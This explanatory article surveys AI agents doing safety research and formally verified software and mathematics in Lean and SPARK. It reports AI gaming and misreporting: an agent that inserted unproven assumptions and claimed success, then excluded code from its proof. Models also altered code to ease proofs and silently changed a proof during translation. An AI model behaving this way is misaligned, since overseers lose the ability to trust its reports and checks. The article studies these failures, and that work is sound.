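Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method, its motivation and at least five earlier works. The system froze the paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent couldn't invent a reason afterwards to fit the score. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Overseers therefore have a record of why each method was designed as it was, including methods that fail. But a method can work for a reason other than the one stated in its paper.

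The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which a weak result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Fractions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 have an average of 0.28 but a geometric mean of 0.2. If any fraction is zero, the geometric mean is zero. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

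For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. An automated auditor that makes up its own scenarios found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

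The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the best agent method beat theirs on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

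Each method also had to pass a check that it hadn't made the model less capable. The check used 200 to 300 questions per test, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods for all ten problems passed, even though they all lowered the score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model is as capable as before.

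Most of the 1,601 methods were familiar. Of those for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. The researchers also ran extra agents that could use only methods an AI judge considered novel, and the benchmark scores were as good or better. In the auditor's scenarios, the novel method did much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

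The methods became more complex during every run, according to ratings by Claude Sonnet 5. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones had little advantage or did worse. An overseer could therefore ask for simpler methods without necessarily giving up much performance.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result was much better than the April trial's, but the agent had been optimising results in the same kind of audit. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

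### Judging research without a score

In both studies, people had already chosen what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can delegate them even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can check the number. People still have to decide which numbers matter, and some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

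*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge research before it has results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, and could change their scores after discussion.

At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when they felt strongly confident in their judgements. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one of these confident researchers had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs, but this figure applies only to unusually clear cases.

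The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, which are problems discussion can fix. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility. Reading the proposal more carefully wouldn't settle the last two kinds of disagreement.

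The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The time estimate is right, because researchers had 150 minutes for each set of 15 proposals, including the discussion.

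AI models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable outcomes. A separate AI agent wrote all the code for the models, so the test measured how well they chose and interpreted experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with less than half as much computing for its experiments.

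## Security software written by AI agents and proved correct

Anthropic's agents had only scores to guide them. When agents write ordinary software, a prover can check statements about every possible input and report which ones it couldn't prove. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used a prover to guide AI agents writing security software.

Philipp works at secunet, a German IT security company. The agents wrote in SPARK, a version of Ada, the programming language, that is designed for proofs. They produced cryptographic routines, programs that set up secure connections (some of them only prototypes), and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, mainly to save money, and saw no change in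 quality.

Three of the projects together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI costs. One of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, took about six of those hours. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable program and proof, 40 times as long. Including time spent on review and the agents' instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. The paper's headline claim of a 20-to-40-fold saving is based on this one comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative.

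### How deductive verification works

Deductive verification breaks the claim that a program is correct into many small mathematical statements and proves each one. The function below finds the largest number in a list. The lines marked *requires*, *ensures* and *invariant* are for the prover and do nothing when the program runs.

```
function Largest (A, a list of N whole numbers)
   requires    N is at least 1
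   ensures     the result is in A, and no number in A is larger

   M = A[1]
   i = 1
   while i < N:
      invariant   i is between 1 and N
      invariant   M is one of A[1] to A[i], and none of them is larger
      i = i + 1
      if A[i] > M:   M = A[i]
   return M
```

The *requires* line is a precondition, which must be true when another program calls the function. The *ensures* line is a postcondition, which must be true when the function finishes. A loop invariant must be true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The prover needs invariants because the loop can run any number of times, and the prover can't check each case separately.

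The prover turns these lines into proof obligations, the statements it has to prove:

1. The invariants are true at the start. At that point i is 1, N is at least 1, and M is the only number examined so far.
2. The program never reads outside the list. A[1] exists because N is at least 1. Inside the loop, i was less than N before the program added 1, so it is at most N afterwards.
3. Each pass keeps the invariants true. If the new number is larger than M, it is larger than all the earlier ones too, and it becomes M. Otherwise M is still the largest.
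4. The postcondition is true at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer less than N. Since i is at most N, it must equal N, so the second invariant now covers the whole list.

SPARK's prover, GNATprove, passes such statements to the kind of solver that many superoptimizers use. If the loop condition were "i <= N", a solver could report that the second obligation fails for a list of one number, because the program would read A[2].

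Suppose someone types "A[i] < M" by mistake, so that the function returns the smallest number. The program still reads only numbers that exist, and the second obligation still holds. The third fails, but only because someone wrote an invariant about M. Without that invariant and the postcondition, GNATprove would prove all the remaining obligations despite the mistake.

### What GNATprove established

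Most of the agents' software had only the weaker kind of proof, which rules out run-time errors such as reading past the bounds of a list, using memory before anything is stored there, or producing a number too large for its storage.

| Software | Lines of code | Proof obligations | What GNATprove proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct output for the SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 routines; no run-time errors in the rest |
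| Certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of other computers | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correct reading of incoming data; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures |
| Secure web connections (TLS) and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Private network connections (IKEv2) | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| Remote login connections (SSH) | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
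| Hash map, a structure for looking up data | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct output |

"Correct output" means that the code matches a simpler mathematical model. For X25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key, GNATprove showed that the fast code gives the same results as ordinary arithmetic with remainders. The solvers could not prove two obligations in other routines, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

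Philipp's total of 49,280 obligations includes the hash map, which a person wrote. The agents' work accounts for 44,241 of them, in about 75,900 lines. The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much the proofs cover, since the hash map has nearly three per line and the SSH program has about one for every three lines.

### Errors that the proofs missed

| Error | Did proof exclude it? | Other check |
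|---|---|---|
| Run-time errors | Yes, in all the code GNATprove examined | None needed |
| Wrong output from SHA-2, SHA-3, AES or X25519 | Yes, compared with the models | Official test values |
| Wrong number of bits in FrodoKEM | No | Official test values caught it |
| Wrong order of ingredients in SSH keys | No | A connection to OpenSSH caught it |
| Secrets leaking through differences in running time | No | Timing tools, for selected routines |

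FrodoKEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One of its steps, Encode, spreads a message over 64 numbers called coefficients. At the smallest of its three sizes, the message has 128 bits, so each coefficient carries two. At the larger sizes, the message has 192 or 256 bits, so each coefficient must carry three or four, but the agent's code always used two.

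The bits 101110, for example, make three groups of two (10, 11 and 10, or the numbers 2, 3 and 2) but only two groups of three (101 and 110, or 5 and 6). All these numbers fit in memory, so choosing the wrong grouping doesn't necessarily cause a run-time error. GNATprove proved every obligation, but the official test values, which pair inputs with correct outputs, exposed the mistake. The smallest size passed because two bits was the correct group size for it, but the larger sizes failed.

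GNATprove had checked FrodoKEM only for run-time errors, so no specification covered what Encode should produce, although Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. A postcondition taken correctly from the standard would have made the proof fail, but not one the agent had written from the same misreading.

In the SSH program, the agent put two inputs in the wrong order when calculating encryption keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, the first part of the connection succeeded because it didn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had written both ends of the connection with the same mistake, they would have calculated the same wrong keys and been able to decrypt each other's messages.

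When the agent couldn't prove some obligations in ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, it inserted an instruction to assume that they were true and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Philipp banned such instructions, but the agent later excluded code from the proof in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions would go too far, because GNATprove can't examine some necessary code, such as the part that handles network connections.

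None of the checks covered whether the protocols, the rules for exchanging messages, were secure against an attacker. TLS and IKEv2 are supposed to keep messages secret and confirm who is at the other end, and connecting to a legitimate computer doesn't test either of these. For example, a TLS client that never checked the server's certificate could still exchange messages with a genuine server and have no run-time errors. Philipp suggests adding Tamarin, a tool that analyses protocols for such weaknesses.

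### A sorting specification with a missing condition

Ullrich and Hack needed only two conditions to specify sorting, but it is easy to leave a specification gap even in a task this simple. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A prover would confirm that the program meets this specification for every input.

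Each row below adds a condition to those above it. The last column shows an output that meets all the conditions so far when the input is (5, 2, 2, 9).

| Added condition | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in ascending order | An empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Every number in the output is in the input | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
| Every number in the input is in the output | (2, 5, 5, 9) |
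| Each number occurs as often in the output as in the input | (2, 2, 5, 9) |

The first four conditions sound sensible, and a reviewer could easily approve them without noticing that they allow a program to replace a 2 with a 5.

### Making specifications match what people want

Expert reviewers have missed the same kind of gap. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the output to be in both lists and none to appear twice. The reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. It should also have required every shared element to appear in the output.

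Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher, uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what people want into specifications that a computer can check. One way to test a specification before anyone writes the program is to check it against right and wrong answers. It should accept the right ones, which Lahiri calls soundness, and reject the wrong ones, which he calls completeness. For example, if the program should find the numbers that two lists share, the specification should accept (2, 3) as the answer for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4).

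| Answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), which is right | Accepts | Accepts |
| (2, 2) | Rejects | Rejects |
| (2, 3, 4) | Rejects | Rejects |
| (2) | Accepts | Rejects |
| An empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification rejects two of these four wrong answers, so its completeness on this test is 50%. The figure depends on which wrong answers the tester tries, and would have been 100% if the tester had tried only the first two.

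This test still requires someone to know the right answers. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, and describes TiCoder, a system designed to ask the user as few questions as possible. It generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks which output the user wants. If one program lists a shared element twice and another lists it once, one question is enough to choose between them. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

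TiCoder produces no questions when all its programs are based on the same misunderstanding. This matters less when there is an independent statement of the right answer, as there was for FrodoKEM and SSH. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications. With such specifications, the agents' mistakes in FrodoKEM and SSH would have caused proofs to fail.

### lean-zip and optimising code without reading it

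Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, thinks proofs should let people accept code they haven't read. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that people can no longer review AI-written code fast enough, and that a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof covers every input. Under his proposal, people would focus on writing specifications, and AI would write the code and prove that it meets them.

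A slow program can also serve as a specification. To specify a fast sorting program, somebody could write a slow one that repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number, and ask an AI to prove that the two always give the same output. This makes it much harder to overlook a condition, as long as the slow program is correct.

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a project led by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. AI agents wrote a new version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in four steps:

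1. They wrote a clear implementation in Lean, which is also a programming language.
2. They ran it on zlib's existing tests.
3. They proved properties of it, above all that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original.
4. They began writing faster versions and proving them equivalent to the first.

De Moura describes this as converting production software to a verified form "with minimal human guidance". In The Peterman Post's interview *Creator of Lean*, he adds that Morrison gave the AI "a very complicated prompt" and succeeded after a week. The proof covers the new Lean program, but the original zlib, which is written in C and used in many products, remains unverified.

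The main theorem originally applied only to data smaller than one gigabyte, a limit the AI had chosen to make the proof easier. Slides from Lean (2026) show a later version in which the user sets the limit. The theorem doesn't require any compression, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The tests and the other proofs are evidence that lean-zip handles the real format, and benchmarks measure its speed.

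Agents then kept changing the code to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change, so the agents could try risky changes without someone having to inspect each one. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) cites a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

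In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code that play FizzBuzz, a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" multiples of both. The program prints over 330 gigabytes a second, faster than the best human-written program on the same machine. One Lean theorem covers every byte it prints. The specification is short and easy to check, but the agents also wrote the model of the processor and operating system that the theorem relies on. If that model is wrong, the real program's output may not match the specification.

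### Testing the verified code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an earlier search for faults in lean-zip, in which Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation and asked a Claude agent to attack what was left. Over 105 million trial runs on damaged or malicious inputs found no memory errors in the verified code. This is good evidence for de Moura's case, because older compression programs have often had such errors.

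The agent did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. It relied on a false size stated in a file and ran out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each request for memory. If a file triggers a request for the largest number of bytes that 64 bits can represent, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to write far more data there.

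De Moura says in an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel, the part that checks proofs. Kernels can have errors too, but Lean now comes with some that are themselves verified, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Trusting the kernel may be enough for a theorem in mathematics, but anyone who runs lean-zip also has to trust the compiler and the runtime.

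A checked proof holds for every input its statement covers, and De Moura also writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". However, Philipp's agent got past the prover by adding assumptions and leaving code out. Lean has a similar loophole in "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes checking for "sorry" after language models proved four properties of a decompression routine in about 20 minutes. The models had also changed the routine to make it easier to prove.

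### Whether engineers still have to read the code

Philipp concludes that engineers are accountable for AI-written code and "must be able to read and explain it". The study supports part of this, because human review caught the agent assuming what it couldn't prove. But tests caught the errors in FrodoKEM and SSH, and Philipp doesn't report anyone finding a wrong output by reading the code. Several later modules came from a single, largely unattended run, so it seems unlikely that anyone read all 75,900 lines closely. The study gives stronger reasons to read the specifications, the assumptions and the list of code left out of the proof than to read the code itself.

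Philipp didn't compare engineers who could explain the code with engineers who couldn't, or ask anyone to change it later. Changing it might be difficult, because the agent had copied FrodoKEM's logic for each size instead of writing it once, and some comments didn't match the code. If the standard changed, a maintainer would have to correct every copy. GNATprove would not detect an uncorrected copy, because the old code would still be free of run-time errors.

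De Moura gives The Peterman Post an example of a change that required little understanding. De Moura wanted to alter a Lean feature that some proofs in its libraries used. Someone else had written those proofs and de Moura didn't know what they were about, but an AI rewrote them without the feature. Lean could check the new proofs because the statements they had to prove already existed. When people want a program to do something new, they first have to decide what statement to prove.

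## Computer-checked mathematics that few people have read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, has a precise statement but no proof. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. These other zeros determine how irregularly prime numbers occur.

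On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note that didn't contain the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day, though reading all of it in that time would have required a pace of about 200 lines a second.

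### What people had to read

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had a short definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces this definition, which applies to every complex number s and has four parts.

| Part of the definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If s is a zero of the zeta function, |
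| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The condition about 1 exists because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input. According to Fukui, two mathematicians noticed that an early version of the definition depended on this arbitrary value. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the hypothesis would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), showed that the value is about −0.98, but the current definition excludes 1 anyway.

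People also had to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had checked before the proof existed. Finally, they had to look at the list of axioms, the statements assumed without proof. If Alpöge's files had included the hypothesis as an axiom, Lean would have accepted them, but the hypothesis would have appeared in this list. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let the writer of a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, treat objects as equal after grouping them together, and pick an element from any nonempty collection.

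Another way to check a statement is to look at what follows from it. Fukui reports that Sutherland linked the theorem to inequalities about whole numbers that don't mention zeros. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, concerns the sum of a number's divisors. For a whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H. For 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32. A reader can understand this version without knowing what a complex number is.

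According to pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two files hold the whole claim and the other 175,185 hold the proof. Nobody had to read the proof files. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that this version proves exactly the same statements, so people who had accepted those statements had nothing new to read.

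### Questions to ask when a proof "is checked in Lean"

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions for judging such claims. They appear in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to learn Lean. The answers below come from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

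| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the ordinary one? | Yes. It is Mathlib's definition, which experts had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement. |
| Could the proof depend on a bug in Lean? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it. |

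A statement can compile and still be wrong. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would eventually be exposed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that AI agents correctly proved weaker statements than people had intended, so people on the project reviewed the statements' mathematical meaning.

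Some statements are also very long. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its Lean statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the company Axiom Math proved the theorem. If a definition had described the wrong group, the real one would probably have been missing from the list, and the theorem would have been false. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. If one definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be very easy to prove.

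Sources disagree about how many of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October had Lean proofs. Xena says around 45% of them, or about 325 papers, had some Lean code, and also mentions 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write in *The Industrialization of Noise* that OpenAI described 162 papers as machine-verified. That may be a stricter count, since a paper can include Lean code without a Lean proof of its main result. But subtracting the 38 from the 290 still leaves 252, so this alone doesn't explain the difference.

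### Lean's kernel and the bugs of 2026

Lean includes many tools that help people and AI systems write proofs. Errors in most of these tools do no harm, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the resulting proof against Lean's logical rules. Users can also export a proof and run it through checkers that other programmers have written independently, often in other languages. The exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes. According to Sutherland, one of these checkers, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three.

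A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. Even one such bug is serious, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. On 22 July 2026, Lean released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The bug didn't affect the method Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually become 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because the kernel omitted a check. Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). This bug did affect the recommended method, according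 to Lean's notice (2026).

A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs were found in a deliberate search, so they show that a second checker can help, but not that one has ever stopped mathematicians from accepting a false theorem.

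Lean's developers responded to such bugs by adding verified kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura points out that the same compiler bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages.

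The Collatz disproof raised the worry that an AI agent might look for such a bug instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try this without being asked.

### A theorem about every possible algorithm

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. The standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, needs about n × log n operations for n measurements. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about n × √(log n) operations are enough and that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof, which Lean has checked, covers programs that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Maier (2026) describes the proof in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…*.

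For about a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. But these formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method could still be slower at that size. Only tests can show whether it makes a real chip faster, as with AlphaDev's sorting code. Tests could not establish the lower limit, though. A program search might miss a faster method that exists, whereas the theorem rules out a faster method among all programs of this kind, including those nobody has written.

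Such a theorem also depends on how it defines a program. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August. The statement about one computational problem came with 40 definitions of its own, including those of a computer and of checking an answer quickly. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard one before concluding that the theorem is about ordinary computation.

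### Specification, regress and utility

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people trust a theorem because other people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so hardly anyone reads them, and the three concluded that these proofs could never earn the same trust. After OpenAI's October release, De Millo and Lipton restated the argument under three headings.

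DeMillo and Lipton argue that a flawless proof may use the wrong definitions. Euler proved that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians needed another century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes when turning old questions into formal statements.

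OpenAI's August release gives this worry some support. Kallel and El Louadi found that its statements introduced 218 definitions of their own and that, according to OpenAI's records, only AI agents had reviewed the work. One result was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about recovering certain infinite groups from algebras built out of them. A critic soon objected that the groups in the counterexample lacked a required property, and the dispute was unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi think reading the statement cannot settle the dispute, but they also report that the statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean would have rejected a proof about groups that lacked it, and readers need to check only the other definitions.

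The regress argument is that someone has to check the checker. A mathematician who accepts a Lean proof trusts the kernel, the compiler that built it and the computer that ran it. DeMillo and Lipton point to the Collatz disproof and warn that one undetected error in a shared library could spread to everything that relies on it. This is a real risk, but human readers have the same problem. Fukui recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Nobody had checked the details because people trusted the author.

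Finally, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof is, even if the statement and the checker are both perfect. Mathematicians read proofs for techniques they can apply elsewhere, but all they can learn from an unreadable proof is whether it was verified. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because a mathematician knows a result only after working through it.

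The Riemann proof supports the argument about utility. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and the guide still depends on thirteen claims that it doesn't prove. But DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, and the Riemann proof shows that this prediction was wrong.

### Machine checks where referees had failed

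Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who also does mathematics, makes the opposing case. Once people have agreed on a formal statement, a kernel can check its proof better than any referee. People still have to decide beforehand what the statement should be and work out afterwards why it is true.

Fukui learned this from a failed proof. A magic square is a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Fukui claimed to have proved that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought the proof probably contained an error, though they hadn't looked for one, and suggested formalising it in Lean. Fukui did this with AI agents and found the gap. Fukui had shown that a certain formula was not the square of another formula, but the proof required that the formula's value never be a square number. The first doesn't guarantee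 the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of another formula, but when t is 0 its value is 1, a square number.

Lean could still confirm that the theorem would follow if the missing claim were true. So even an incomplete formal proof can give more than a pass or fail result, since Fukui learned from this one exactly what remained to be proved.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than a person could. Some people doubted the program, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof assistant had checked.

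The other case was the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof with 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were only "99% certain" and could not check all the computations. Hales then led a project that finished formalising the proof in 2014. The project took about 20 work-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days this year.

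The Kepler project also shows how subtle a mismatch in a statement can be. Its theorem limits the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r to 0.7405 + c/r, where c is a constant. Kallel and El Louadi report that one reader noticed c could be different for each arrangement, although the intended theorem had a single c for all of them. The conjecture about infinite space still follows, because c/r approaches zero as r grows either way, but only the intended version gives one error limit for every arrangement.

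These precedents support Fukui on correctness, but they are less helpful on understanding. Hales had written out the strategy of the Kepler proof before anyone formalised it, and mathematicians could read that strategy even if they couldn't check the computations. There was no such account of the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it. In a 1994 essay that Fukui cites, William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right.

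Fukui agrees that this work remains to be done, because nobody can apply a method to a new problem without understanding it, but disagrees with DeMillo and Lipton about whether an unread proof counts as a proof. An unread proof does count for someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true.

### Written proofs that differ from their Lean versions

AI systems often write one proof in ordinary mathematical language and another in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean version can be correct even when the written one is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean,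 it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, although the original proof was wrong.

They found less obvious differences between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI proved that solutions can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One step bounds the size of a function using the derivatives of another. The written proof uses the first four derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. The written claim is therefore stronger, and Lean hasn't confirmed it. For another step, the Lean version has a different bound and a different argument from the written proof.

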